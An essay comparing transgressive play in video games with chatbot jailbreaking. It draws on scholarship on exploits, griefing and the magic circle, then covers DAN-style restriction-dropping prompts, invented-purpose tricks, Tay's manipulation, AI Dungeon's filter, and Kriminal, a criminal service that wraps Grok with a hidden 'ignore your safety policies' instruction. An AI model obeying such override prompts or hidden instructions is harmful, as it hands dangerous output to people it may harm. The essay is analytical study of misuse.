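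Consalvo's other lasting contribution is the idea of gaming capital, the standing players gain from what they know and can do in games. It is the equivalent of what sociologists call "cultural capital," the advantages people get from knowing about such things as art and music. A child who knew the Konami Code by heart in the late 1980s had gaming capital. Magazines such as *Nintendo Power* and gadgets such as the Game Genie, which temporarily altered a game in the player's favor, helped shape players' ideas of how to play. Gaming capital may explain why people write long, free walkthroughs for strangers on sites such as GameFAQs. It may also explain some of the purists' restraint, since winning without help impresses people more.

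### The player a game is made for

Game designers imagine a player who wants the treasure, follows the story and fights the monster at the end. In *I Fought the Law*, Espen Aarseth (2007) calls this figure the implied player. Real players take on this role when they start playing, and it limits where they can go and what they can choose. Aarseth draws on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea that a game masters its players.

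Some people struggle against the role, which Aarseth calls transgressive play. They break rules, use bugs or play in a style that the designer never predicted. He regards such play as central to understanding players, however few people engage in it. Jørgensen's overview of the field, *Transgressive Play* (2022), quotes his description of it as "a symbolic gesture against the tyranny of the game". The gesture helps players regain a sense of being individuals. Aarseth adds that this may be an illusion, because they are still using the game's own machinery to rebel. For example, a player who climbs out of the map in a way the designer didn't plan is still acting within the software.

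*Watching different play styles* (Pan, 2025) shows how varied this play can be. Pan collected 300 popular streams of unusual play in *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom*, posted between May 2023 and May 2024, and compared them with two sets of rules. "Ideal" rules are what the designers expect of players, which in this game means exploring, inventing things and finding new ways to build and fight. "Actual" rules are the conventions that players have developed among themselves.

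In the mildest streams, people stayed within the ideal rules but still surprised the designers, for instance by sticking logs together to reach places. Speedrunners went further and disregarded the story to finish as fast as possible. Those who did this without glitches broke the ideal rules but kept the actual ones. Pan classes the remaining streams as cheating because the streamers broke the actual rules, typically with glitches or modified software. Pan finds that players in all three groups took pleasure in destruction and discovery, and suggests that transgressive play is more about exploring what a game might unexpectedly do than about breaking rules. The sample can't show how common any of this is, since Pan searched for words such as "glitch" and "unexpected" and chose the most popular results.

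In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Gamer*, Theresa Jean Tanenbaum (2013) objects to the idea, implied by talk of tyranny and struggle, that players are saboteurs. Many players enjoy a story and want it to work. Tanenbaum describes stopping to hunt for treasure in the adventure game *Uncharted: Drake's Fortune* while mercenaries were chasing her character. She was still enjoying the suspense, although to an observer this looks like contempt for the plot, since a real fugitive wouldn't stop to search the bushes. She compares the pleasures of treasure hunting and suspense to tracks in a music recording that play at the same time.

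Tanenbaum also thinks the fear of saboteurs makes games worse. Some designers respond by restricting what players can do, with invisible walls and characters nobody can kill. Others give up on telling a story and provide an open world instead. Both approaches assume an implied player who is out to cause trouble, and players who meet an invisible wall tend to test it. Tanenbaum would prefer designers to make clear what they want players to do and to treat them as collaborators. She sees the search for bugs and exploits as one way people learn how a game works.

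The objection is fair to most players, but part of Aarseth's claim can still hold, because the same person can cooperate with a story for thirty hours and then spend an evening trying to climb out of the map. Tanenbaum similarly doubts that people stay in one player type. The best-known typology, by the game designer Richard Bartle, divides players into achievers, explorers, socializers and killers, who enjoy acting on other players. When Tanenbaum plays *Grand Theft Auto IV* alone, she works through the missions and resents the police for interrupting her, but when friends are watching, she goes looking for the police.

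### Exploits and the unpopular superhero

An exploit uses a flaw in a game's code or rules to gain something the designer did not intend. The game scholar David Myers gives an example from the online game *World of Warcraft* in *Play Redux* (2010). A guild, a team of people who regularly play together, had found positions from which it could attack monsters that could not attack back. It had also worked out how to lure the most valuable monsters away from the rest. The game's company warned the guild, but it carried on the next night.

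Myers describes this as playing *with* the rules instead of within them. Someone who unplugs the game also steps outside the rules, but that ends the game. Players who use an exploit keep playing and need most of the rules to keep working, much as Huizinga's cheat needs the other poker players to trust the cards.

Myers also argues that the best players become less tolerant of a game's rules as they improve, and go on testing and bending them long after they have learned them. People who practice on a flight simulator, by contrast, make fewer forbidden moves as they improve, because they want to learn to fly. He deliberately draws his evidence from expert play, so the claim is better supported for devoted players than for casual ones. Still, it helps explain why rule-breaking doesn't disappear once everybody understands the game.

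In his own most famous experiment, Myers broke no official rules. He played a hero named Twixt in *City of Heroes*, an online game of superheroes and villains. In 2006 the developers added a zone where the two sides were supposed to fight over a set of bunkers. Many players used the zone more sociably and had customs about how to fight there, but Myers ignored the customs and played to win.

Players most hated a tactic called "droning". Twixt could teleport an opponent to his side, so he stood next to one of the security drones guarding the heroes' base and teleported villains into its range. The drone vaporized them instantly. Players complained to the game's moderators, who did nothing, and Myers took their inaction as confirmation that the tactic was legal.

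By his count, Twixt won the zone hundreds of times over about a year on three servers, while his opponents won it fewer than twenty times. He typically defeated ten to twenty villains a night. Opponents still said he had no skill, and when he posted the game's combat log, several denied that he had ever beaten them. After about three months, his group of players threw him out for droning a respected member who was playing as a villain. Somebody asked in the chat, "Everybody hates Twixt, huh?", and one stranger threatened to kill him in real life.

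Myers borrowed his method from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose students broke everyday social conventions to see how people would restore order. Myers concluded that the community cared about preserving its friendships and hardly at all about the rules of the game. He also argued that groups like this suppress the eccentric players who find out what a system can do. Other players who relied on teleporting changed their tactics or left the zone, which supports at least part of his argument.

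The people he played against remember it differently. In the forum thread *'Twixt'?*, one of them disputes that nobody else was using the zone properly. This player writes that there was plenty of fighting, and that Twixt would pull people out of ongoing battles and drop them among computer-controlled enemies. *Transgressive Behavior*, a sarcastic blog post, quotes Twixt's chat, including many a "hoho" and "vengence weenie alert!", which is hard to reconcile with a neutral test of the rules. Myers answered his critics in another thread, *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*, where he said that droning and similar tricks were not representative of how Twixt played. In the book he says that he used the tactic "whenever necessary and available". Both statements could be true, but they leave it unclear how often he used the tactic players hated most, and the main witness is Myers himself, who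 both ran the experiment and provoked the other players.

Whether Twixt was playing properly depends on whose concepts we use, even if his account is entirely accurate. In Suits's terms, he was a legitimate player because he accepted the rules and the goal, while the villains who came to the battle zone to chat were triflers. In Huizinga's terms, he looks more like a spoilsport because he refused to join the game the others had made for themselves. In Pan's terms, he was a cheat because he followed the ideal rules but broke the actual ones.

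### Counterplay

In *Playing Against the Grain*, Alan Meades (2013) interviewed and observed people who cheated, griefed, glitched, modified games or hacked the Xbox 360 console, mostly around first-person shooters. He called all of this counterplay, which he defined as play that opposes the code governing how people are supposed to use a game. In the *Introduction* to his 2015 book on counterplay, the term covers play that players and observers understand as oppositional, antisocial or even criminal. Twixt's teleporting, for example, falls outside the earlier definition because it did not go against the code, but it could fall under the later one because many observers found it antisocial.

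Companies and ordinary players often talk about counterplay as if it were a disease, something hostile that spreads and has to be contained. Meades examined how counterplayers describe it themselves and compared their accounts with five other ways people talk about transgression: as resistance, mastery, identity, creativity or carnival. A carnival is a period when a community suspends its norms and lets people mock what they normally respect. A glitch hunter can talk about mastery when a difficult glitch works, and about identity when their glitching team gets the credit.

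Resistance, which is close to Aarseth's gesture against tyranny, is only one of the five. Meades found motives that contradicted one another and could not reduce them to hostility toward games or the people who play them. He came to see counterplay as an unavoidable by-product of giving compelling games to a mass audience, but his thesis also describes it as frequent, disruptive and expensive to put right. Interviews are, however, a poor way to measure how many people engage in it.

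### Play that hurts or unsettles

A player of *ARK: Survival Evolved*, in which people are stranded on an island with dinosaurs, once spent hours begging for help on the game's public chat channel. Another player had shot him with a tranquilizer, handcuffed him and filled his inventory with stones so that he couldn't move. When he asked why, the captor said, "I hate Americans." He couldn't open his map to tell anyone where he was, and he couldn't starve to death and start again because the captor kept force-feeding him.

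Jørgensen and Karlsen tell this story in their introduction to *Transgression in Games and Play* (2018). The captor broke none of the game's rules and could have said it was only a game. Many players joined the effort to free the prisoner, and some may have had a wonderful time.

The *ARK* captor seems to have been griefing, which means taking pleasure in spoiling the game for somebody else. Some related practices look much the same to the victim. Ganking is killing a player who is too disadvantaged to put up a fight. Marcus Carter, another game scholar, uses "treacherous play" for deceiving and betraying others to gain an advantage in the game. A traitor who empties the team's treasury wants the treasure, while a griefer might do it to enjoy the team's distress. Players also harass others to make them play a certain way, as some of Twixt's opponents did.

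Much of the vocabulary for this kind of play comes from Jaakko Stenros, whose chapter in the same collection catalogs the ways play departs from the wholesome ideal. Griefing is often what he calls one-sided social play, in which only one party sees the situation as playful. A milder example comes from *City of Heroes*, where a quirk in the code made it more efficient to start certain missions with a large group. Advanced players would invite beginners, say nothing to them, and throw them out once the mission had begun. The advanced players saw this as a clever exploit, while the beginners, who had accepted a friendly invitation, had no idea why they were suddenly alone.

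In brink play, people use a game as an excuse to do something that would normally break a social norm. Teenagers playing spin the bottle can kiss somebody they would never dare to approach, and explain the kiss as part of the game. Huizinga described an older case, the "rags" at English universities, in which students were noisy and disorderly in defiance of authority. In earlier times the police had tolerated the excesses of young men of rank under the same name, though the excuse presumably worked less well for young men without rank.

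Taboo play involves acts that people find unacceptable even when they know that it is play. Stenros's examples include playing with themes of incest, rape and racism, and Jørgensen suggests that games built around such themes would count too. *RapeLay*, a 2006 game that depicts rape, drew wide criticism although everyone in it was fictional. What people find unacceptable varies with time and place, and between communities of players. In 1976, *Death Race* shocked critics because it was an arcade game in which drivers scored points for running people over.

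Scholars use "dark play" in several senses. The performance theorist Richard Schechner meant play that subverts its own order, so much that the play itself may break down. A play fight can become dark when the blows get harder and neither person is sure whether the other is still joking. Other writers reserve the term for deception, where some participants don't know they are in a game or misunderstand what sort of game it is. The target of a practical joke is in this position until somebody explains it. The term can also mean play with disturbing themes, which overlaps with taboo play.

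These categories describe situations, and one incident can fit several. The *ARK* kidnapping was one-sided, and the captor's remark about Americans suggests that the game may also have been an excuse for real hostility. An outsider can see the handcuffs and the stones but has to guess at the pleasure that separates griefing from treachery or plain harassment. According to Jørgensen, researchers often study such behavior as toxicity or abuse rather than play. This avoids dignifying it but makes it harder to explain why, as Myers points out, harmful play seems to give people the same direct enjoyment as play that parents and teachers approve of. A theory that treats all play as healthy practice for life doesn't explain this well.

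### Critics of the magic circle

All these cases challenge the idea that play happens in a world apart. The main criticism of the magic circle is that no such boundary exists, because money, status and prejudice affect play too. Stephanie Boluk and Patrick LeMieux made this case in *Metagaming* (2017), and LeMieux followed it with a conference talk called "Fuck Golf". Golf was Suits's favorite example of a game, purely a matter of balls, clubs and holes. LeMieux quoted an interview in which Donald Trump told *Golf Digest* that golf should be "aspirational" and not a game for every level of society. Players' income isn't part of the rules of golf, but it strongly affects who gets onto the course, so an account that considers only what happens there leaves out much of what golf is.

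Video games offer many similar examples of play overlapping with ordinary life. In *City of Heroes*, bored players could sell their characters on eBay. In 2012, according to the textbook that reprints Consalvo's article, South Korea's culture ministry proposed a ban on "farming", in which people spend hours collecting virtual items to sell to other players, with penalties that could include jail. Huizinga said that play involves no material interest and that no profit can come of it. By that standard, a farmer isn't playing, even if someone else does exactly the same things in the same game for fun.

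Mitchell thinks the critics are too hard on Suits, whose idea of a game's institution already includes the course, the spectators and much else. Huizinga's critics, similarly, often attack a more secure magic circle than the one he described. He thought the mood of play was unstable and that ordinary life could break in at any moment, through an interruption, a broken rule or a player who stopped feeling it.

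A more modest idea survives the criticism, which is that people can agree to give certain acts a different meaning for a while. Boxers agree that a punch is a move in a contest and not an assault. The punch can still break a nose, and the agreement covers only the people who made it, so a boxer who hits a spectator can't appeal to the rules of boxing. The prisoner in *ARK* is a harder case. He had agreed to play a game in which other people could attack and capture him, but probably not to spend hours in handcuffs because of his nationality.

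## How far jailbreaking resembles breaking the rules of a game

Someone who coaxes a chatbot past a refusal is much like a player who climbs out of a game's map. Both have found a limit that somebody else set, and they enjoy getting past it. This similarity explains a fair amount about why people jailbreak. It doesn't help much in judging the harm they might do, because people can use a chatbot's answer outside the chat, while most of what happens in a game has no effect outside it.

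### The user a chatbot is made for

Companies that build chatbots plan for an implied user, much as game designers plan for an implied player. ChatGPT advised Willison to talk to a friend or a professional, which would have suited someone drifting toward crime. Willison was only playing, and the mismatch was probably part of the joke.

Designers of ordinary games can check how well real players match the implied player. In *ChatGPT*, Fellner (2024) explains that designers usually watch people play early versions and judge the design successful if players behave as expected. Chatbot developers have a harder job because a text box accepts any sentence and because, as Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng point out, companies didn't create these models with one practical goal in mind. Someone who asks for a story about a bank robbery may not know whether they are the kind of user the developer expected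 until the chatbot answers.

Fellner studied "queer play", in which players subvert a game's systems and goals to pursue queer desires that the game doesn't accommodate. Some methods are invasive, meaning that players change the game itself, as when one player added letters to the fantasy game *Skyrim* that reveal same-sex relationships between its characters. With non-invasive methods, players leave the software alone and use it in unexpected ways, such as reading a friendship between two men as a secret romance.

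The distinction between invasive and non-invasive rule-breaking applies well to AI. A jailbreak is non-invasive because the user types into the same box as everyone else, much as Aarseth's rebellious players still use the game's own mechanics. Removing the trained refusals from an open-weight model is invasive. It also leaves nothing to overcome, so it should appeal more to people who want the output than to people who want the contest, although some people enjoy the technical work itself.

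Fellner also built a small game whose characters ran on ChatGPT, so players could hold open conversations with them. Players who used this freedom for queer play felt more autonomous, but their overall experience was not very different from that of other players. Players can depart from the script of such a game without a hack. They can break a restriction only if the designer has added one, and the same is true of chatbot users and developers. Transgressive play still describes jailbreaking well, but the role users resist is much vaguer than that of a hero on a quest.

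### A refusal as an obstacle

Providers consider their safeguards essential, but for someone who has no use for the answer, a refusal is the kind of unnecessary obstacle that Suits thought games consist of.

Suits's players also accept the rules of their game, whereas jailbreakers don't accept the provider's. But jailbreakers often accept rules of their own, as Willison did with his blunt opening. Mountaineers similarly have no agreement with the mountain, but they would think it pointless to take a helicopter to the top. For jailbreakers, the safeguard is the obstacle, and they decide which ways of getting past it count.

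By this standard, people who paste in somebody else's jailbreak are like a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit. Of the 27 posts that Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng classified as tricking, 14 simply asked ChatGPT to drop its restrictions, and many users did this with DAN, a standard prompt that was already circulating. Some of them may have been more interested in what ChatGPT would say without its restrictions than in the challenge of removing them. One user, for example, asked its supposedly unrestricted persona about its biggest pet peeve.

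Failed attempts can add to the appeal. Fellner cites Juul's argument that players are willing to fail because failure makes eventual success feel earned. Similarly, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng found that users who challenged ChatGPT with sums or factual questions often expressed triumph when the AI was "defeated". They also describe tricking as a competition in which the user tries to outwit the AI.

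But a game designer usually wants players to win eventually and adjusts the difficulty to make sure they can, whereas a chatbot provider would prefer that nobody won. The best safeguards now delay experts for hours, and few people would enjoy a puzzle that took an expert that long and gave a beginner no sign of progress. Suits's idea therefore better explains why someone starts jailbreaking than how long they will continue.

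### Trophies and patches

A screenshot of a successful jailbreak gives a user status, much as knowing a secret code does for a video game player. The audience may also influence what people try. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng first sampled the 200 posts with the most comments, but dropped that sample because it was skewed toward controversial subjects. This shows that controversial posts get attention, but not that they win respect, because people also comment on things they dislike.

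Gaming capital loses its value when everybody has it. Fellner, drawing on Consalvo, gives the example of cheat devices for the *Pokémon* games, which let players summon at will the rare "shiny" creatures that others had treated as trophies because they were so hard to find. Publishing a jailbreak has a similar effect, since a screenshot proves very little once anyone can paste in the prompt. A person who wants status therefore has a reason to publish quickly, while the achievement is still rare, and then look for something new.

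Patches help supply new challenges. When OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions in January 2023, it created new limits for anyone who had already tested all the old ones. Online game developers do the same whenever they close an exploit, and their players start looking for the next one.

Jailbreaking differs from speedrunning in two ways. Speedrunners can often keep an old version of a game and continue using a favorite glitch, but people whose chatbot runs on a company's servers have to use whatever version the company offers. A patch to a chatbot can also inconvenience people who never tried to break anything, such as the programmers whose routine requests set off Fable 5's new classifier. Neither difference weakens the comparison as an explanation of why people jailbreak.

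### Why "exploit" is a better word than "cheat"

People who cheat at a game break rules that other players rely on. Chatbot users agree to terms of service, and a provider can ban them for breaking those terms. But users accept the terms because they have no other choice, and hardly anyone opens a ChatGPT account because they want it to refuse their requests.

Users often can't tell what a chatbot's rules are until they break one, which makes it hard to call them cheats. One person in Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng's sample asked ChatGPT to talk like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. ChatGPT declined with the words "I'm afraid I can't do that", which is HAL's most famous line. Another person asked whether it preferred Discord or Telegram, two messaging services, and got an error message about a content policy violation.

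Some jailbreaks involve a pretence like that of Huizinga's cheat, since a user who invents an innocent purpose is pretending to be the implied user. Ten of the 27 tricking posts relied on changing the user's stated purpose. But these users are deceiving software, and some video game players insist that you can only cheat another person.

"Exploit" fits better because people can exploit a flaw without having promised anyone anything. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng also conclude that people who trick ChatGPT treat it as "something to exploit", although they use the phrase more broadly, to mean a resource to get the full benefit from.

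Even "exploit" fits jailbreaking imperfectly. An exploit in a game often depends on one particular mistake, which the developer can correct. A jailbreak that gets past a trained refusal may not depend on any single mistake, and a fix for one wording may leave similar ones working. Calling something an exploit also doesn't excuse it, as the company still warned the *World of Warcraft* guild for using one.

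Jailbreakers never agreed to the chatbot's limits, which is a good reason to stop calling them cheats. Jailbreaking can still be compared to breaking the rules of a game, because plenty of transgressive play also targets limits that players never agreed to.

### Prizes that keep working outside the game

A golf ball in a hole is worth nothing once the round is over, and neither are some of the texts that jailbreakers extract, such as the sentence "I have been PWNED" in HackAPrompt. But accurate instructions for making a weapon keep working after the game, whatever the players agreed, and they work equally well for someone who wanted a trophy and someone who wanted a weapon.

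Games affect the real world too, since some players sell virtual items for real money. But a game's operator can usually limit the damage. If players find a way to duplicate gold, the company can delete the copies or restore an earlier state of the game. An AI company can't delete answers that people have saved on their own computers.

The problem gets worse when people copy jailbreaks. Players share exploits too, but the Konami Code only made games easier. A jailbreak that someone finds for fun can reach thousands of people within a day, and some of them may be criminals who don't share the finder's motives.

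Because of these objections, "it was only a game" is not a valid defence of jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. Play can still explain why someone looked for the jailbreak, since a person can have the same motives as a glitch hunter and cause harm that a glitch hunter couldn't.

The objections also have less force when the output is fiction, because nobody dies in a fictional murder and readers can usually keep it separate from real life. Their force depends on whether the text gives somebody a new ability or affects someone who never agreed to play.

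### Tay and the people who weren't playing

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline 16 hours later. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes the episode. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. It told jokes, played games such as Two Truths and a Lie, and commented on people's selfies. A Microsoft researcher said the company had designed it as entertainment, so the design already assumed that users would play with it.

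Some users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler and calling the Moon landings a hoax. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their private conversations with it as proof of their success, and explained how they had used one of its features to make it repeat racist statements. Using the feature this way was an exploit, because the feature worked as designed but the users applied it to a purpose Microsoft hadn't intended.

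Tay then insulted the game designer Zoe Quinn, who was already the target of a long harassment campaign and had never agreed to play. Quinn posted a screenshot and wrote, "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me." Griefing seems the right word for users who hoped to upset people, and Stenros's one-sided social play covers those who didn't care who saw the result. Neff and Nagy analyzed 1,000 tweets about Tay, but these mostly show what people thought of the affair, so we can't use them to work out how many of the users behind it belonged to each group.

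The incident also hurt Microsoft, mainly through embarrassment. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized but blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". The company switched Tay back on a week later and quickly had to take it offline again. Critics replied that Microsoft had released an easily abused bot on a platform with a well-known harassment problem. Neff and Nagy think Lee's statement reflects the common assumption that people should use a technology as its designers intended. A game company that assumed this would often be surprised, because players regularly use games in ways the designers didn't intend.

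Microsoft based Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot that behaved much better. XiaoIce had 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social networks, and was known for playful conversation and for listening to people with broken hearts. Neff and Nagy note that these networks were less public than Twitter. If people were corrupting Tay partly to impress or upset an audience, we would expect less of this where fewer people could watch. But the two chatbots also differed in language, country and the culture of their platforms, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the audience mattered.

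### AI Dungeon and the broken circle

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which players type whatever they like and a language model continues the story. Its implied player, the kind of player its design assumes, is unpredictable. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon Was Changing the Face of AI Generated Content*, the game had more than a million players and six million stories within about two months. In April 2021 its operator, Latitude, introduced a filter to prevent sexual content involving children. Latitude was using OpenAI's technology at the time and had to comply with OpenAI's content policy.

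A Wired report, preserved by the AI Incident Database, says that some players complained of a warning from the filter when they mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Others wrote explicit stories that involved only adults, a popular use of the game, and objected that staff might now read them. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that, according to Latitude, moderators would stop reading if the filter seemed to have made a mistake, but if it seemed to be right, they "may look at the user's other stories".

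The players wanted to write their stories in private, and most of their complaints weren't about losing a contest with the filter. They were much more like the frustrated users of Character.AI than like Willison, and many weren't adversarial at all. Some players were presumably using the game to write about the sexual abuse of children. Stenros's concept of taboo play may describe what they were doing, but that doesn't oblige an operator to provide the material.

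The magic circle is more useful for understanding everyone else's anger. Players had treated their stories as separate from the outside world, and now learned that an outsider might read them. One player told Wired that the community felt betrayed. From their point of view, Latitude was the spoilsport. Latitude had also made Tanenbaum's mistake of designing for saboteurs, so thousands of cooperative players ran into limits they couldn't see and felt accused.

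The accusation was sometimes false. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that its first filters banned people automatically, sometimes wrongly, and says that many players weren't to blame for the offending content. Latitude had given the model extra training on stories, and community members found unsafe material in that training data. The model could therefore produce forbidden content unprompted, as Luda did with some of its users. A comparison with games that considers only the player's intentions would miss these cases, in which people encountered a flaw in the product without trying to exploit it.

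Players lost accounts and privacy because of the mistakes. The mistakes also damaged Latitude's reputation, as the game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. The game's Discord server, where players chatted, closed for a while because its moderators were overwhelmed.

Latitude stopped having staff read stories in August 2021. In its current AI Dungeon guidebook, it promises never to moderate unpublished single-player stories or penalize players for what they write in them. The remaining limits apply to the AI. The software prepares several possible continuations, and if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. Latitude has kept its rule against material that promotes the sexual exploitation of children, but players will therefore rarely see a refusal, which also leaves those who seek obstacles with fewer to overcome.

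### The Research Chamber and play without resistance

In late September 2026, somebody used a new study of "pain" signals in language models to build Research Chamber, a website that became known as an AI torture chamber. It puts three models into four "chambers". *‘Torturing’ LLMs Is Not Real* (Hawking, 2026) reports that one chamber is named after the horror film *Saw* and tests whether "a model in pain" will press a button that stops the pain but deletes the model's last saved version.

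Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, explains the method, which came from a paper called *The Pain Axis*. The researchers wrote sentences about painful situations and recorded the numbers inside each model just before it completed the words "I feel". They did the same for related subjects, such as anger, threats and bodily sensations that don't hurt, and subtracted one set from the other. Adding the difference back into a model while it writes pushes its language toward worthlessness, failure and hurt. At the highest doses, the models produce repetition or nonsense. Landymore (2026), in *The Only Thing Dumber Than Someone Creating an "AI Torture Chamber"*, visited the site and found a model stuck repeating the invented word "unindulging", which sounds like the effect of such a dose.

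The robot prison project isn't jailbreaking, because its maker ran small open models and altered their internal workings. The maker didn't have to talk a model out of refusing, and there was no provider to ban the account. In Fellner's terms, the method was invasive. Koebler (2026), in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, calls the project a "glorified text adventure game". Hawking compares the maker to a person who always sides with Caesar's Legion, a brutal faction in *Fallout: New Vegas*. The game's designers included that choice, so a player who makes it breaks no rule, but other people may still find the player odd.

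Taboo play therefore fits better than cheating or exploiting. Griefing would require a victim, and people were arguing about whether there was one. Some critics believed that the models were suffering or might be. Koebler, Landymore and Hawking dismiss this outright. The paper is more careful, stating that it hasn't shown that a model consciously experiences the signal and that it isn't clear whether language models can be conscious at all. The researchers also removed an early claim that models would harm users to relieve the simulated pain, although headlines repeating it are still online.

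The maker's motive is unclear, and Hawking could only wonder what such a person gets out of it. The clearest harm was to the maker, who reportedly received death threats. Critics reported the project to GitHub, which hosted the code, and one asked whether there were legal ways to put pressure on the company. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the paper, called the project "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting". The second objection doesn't depend on whether a model can suffer, because it could be about what staging torture does to people.

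### What curiosity leaves out

Suits's idea of the unnecessary obstacle explains why Willison kept playing against ChatGPT when Copilot was offering him crimes without resistance, because it makes the difficulty part of what the player wants. Curiosity doesn't explain his persistence, though it is enough to explain a person who tries something to find out whether a chatbot will do it and stops once they know.

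Gaming capital explains why people publish jailbreaks, because somebody who wants standing gains very little from an unpublished success. People can satisfy their curiosity in private, and posting a jailbreak may help the provider fix the flaw sooner. Griefing is a different motive, and some of Tay's users may have cared less about what the chatbot could say than about who would have to read it.

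The concepts of the implied player and the magic circle explain conflicts between users and operators better than they explain users' motives. For example, when Latitude policed what it saw as a product, its players thought it was reading their private writing. The term "exploit" describes what a person does to a system, and people can do it out of boredom, spite or greed.

When someone publishes a jailbreak for a new model, people with different motives should react differently. Those who were curious can read the result and lose interest. Those who want status should also move on, preferably to a model that nobody has jailbroken yet. But those who enjoy overcoming the obstacle can ignore the published answer and try for themselves, as people do with a crossword when the solution is on the back page.

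## How playful probing differs from malicious misuse

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Inie and colleagues quote the explanation that he made it "simply to see if it could be done". The program spread much faster than he expected, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers slowed to a halt or crashed. Morris did not want to harm anybody, but his program caused about as much disruption as deliberate sabotage would have.

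### Motive, intention, foresight and effect

Someone who calls Morris's experiment harmless could be talking about his motive, his intention, what he foresaw or its effect. People arguing about jailbreaking often switch from one of these to another.

Motive is why a person acts, and Morris was curious. Intention is what the person means to bring about, and Morris meant to put his program on computers he had no permission to use. Foresight is what the person knows may follow. Morris saw that copies could pile up on one machine and slow it down, so he had the program check each computer for an existing copy. Administrators could have kept the program out by faking a positive result, so he had it copy itself anyway after one in seven positive results, which turned out to be far too often. Effect is what happens, and the program caused a miserable few days for strangers.

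In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a US appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction. The judges held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to cause damage, so his curiosity was not a defense.

"Playful" describes a user's motive and "malicious" describes their intention, so one person can seem to be both. Griefers, for example, attack for fun and intend to make someone suffer. They belong with malicious users because their enjoyment doesn't lessen the victim's suffering.

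Other people don't intend harm but go ahead knowing that it may well follow. Criminal lawyers call this recklessness when the risk is unjustified. Someone who posts working instructions for a weapon to show off a jailbreak may have much the same motive as a person solving a crossword. They may not want anyone to build the weapon, but unlike the crossword solver, they know their readers could use what they post to do harm.

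### A table of harms

The jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2022–23 brought up many possible harms without being asked. The researchers sorted these harms by whether the prompt writer was seeking the harmful result and by who received it first.

| | The user receives it | Other people receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the harmful result | Drug recipes, ideas for crimes, ways to evade tax, help with cheating at homework, leaked personal information, suggestions of self-harm | Automated hacking, phone scams, spam, bullying on social media, physical injury by a robot |
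| The user does not want it | Suggestions of self-harm, false information that the user relies on, violent or pornographic content, possibly shown to children | Reinforced bias, worse service for some groups of people |

Playful jailbreaking mostly belongs in the top left cell. One participant said of a rude answer that only the user sees, "who cares, right?" The same participant saw social media bots differently if people could trick them into insulting others by name, because the user would then be "trolling people indirectly through a bot". The bottom row has little to do with jailbreaking. For example, a participant testing a counseling chatbot described some everyday problems to it, and it suggested suicide.

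A chatbot's output can be less alarming when the user worked hard to get it. A user who spends twenty turns goading a chatbot into saying something vile is unlikely to be shocked when it does. But a leak of somebody's private data is just as alarming after twenty turns, because nobody can tell how many turns the next leak will take.

The table sorts harms better than it sorts people. A drug recipe is in the left column only because the user reads it first, and it moves to the right column once the user cooks and sells the drug. Inie and colleagues call the person on the receiving end a "subject" instead of a "victim" partly because a user who gets help with tax evasion is hardly a victim. The top row also mixes two intentions, since a hobbyist who only wants to get the chatbot to print a recipe shares a cell with a dealer who wants the recipe followed.

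### The argument that playful users are harmless

The argument for not worrying about playful users is that they don't want the output and so don't act on it, and that text is harmless unless someone acts on it.

Playful users are, by definition, mainly not after the output, but some may also want it. Many people in the UK survey gave both fun and information as reasons. Success can also change what a person wants. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a working password-stealing program on a dare now has that program, and may start to think about using it to get into an ex-partner's email.

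It is less certain that people who don't want the output will refrain from acting on it. Publishing a jailbreak is an action, and it is much of the fun for people who play for an audience. In some systems, the output is itself an action. One of Inie and colleagues' participants imagined a robot that took orders in plain English and said that a prompt could make it "take someone's eye out". This could happen without anyone reading the output and deciding to use it. Similarly, getting an AI agent that can send emails or run code past a safeguard may be enough to cause harm.

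A jailbreak can also hurt people even if nobody uses the output. The participant who imagined the robot had also told an acquaintance how to attack a website that generated illustrated stories for children. The acquaintance tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded. Nobody had a use for these pictures, but a child could have seen them.

Some of the damage comes from how other people react. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It is reasonable to blame the government for the shutdown rather than the researchers who found the technique, but many people still lost a tool because of a jailbreak that had harmed no one.

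Playful users do very little harm when the system can only produce text, they keep the text to themselves and they have no use for it. This may describe most attempts, because someone who gets a rude limerick out of a chatbot usually has no reason to publish the method. But nobody has measured how many jailbreakers publish their methods, and most objections to playful jailbreaking are about those who do.

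### What happens to a published jailbreak

Only one of the early jailbreakers in Inie and colleagues' study recalled any negative feedback about publishing jailbreaks. It came from a reader who worried about imitators and said that publicizing jailbreaks was turning them into "a new passion". By 2026 there was also a market for jailbreaks.

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals. Its homepage, which the security company ThreatDown examined in August 2026, advertises an AI that answers everything, with no filters. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, lists prices from free to $99 a month, with extras such as a dossier on a person for under a dollar. The sellers say Kriminal is not a jailbreak of somebody else's model, but ThreatDown found that it probably is. The site's code lists Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, as the main engine,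 and the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when researchers asked it to drop its persona. It then revealed text that Kriminal adds to every request, telling the model to ignore its safety policies. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but the researchers found no other evidence that Kriminal uses it.

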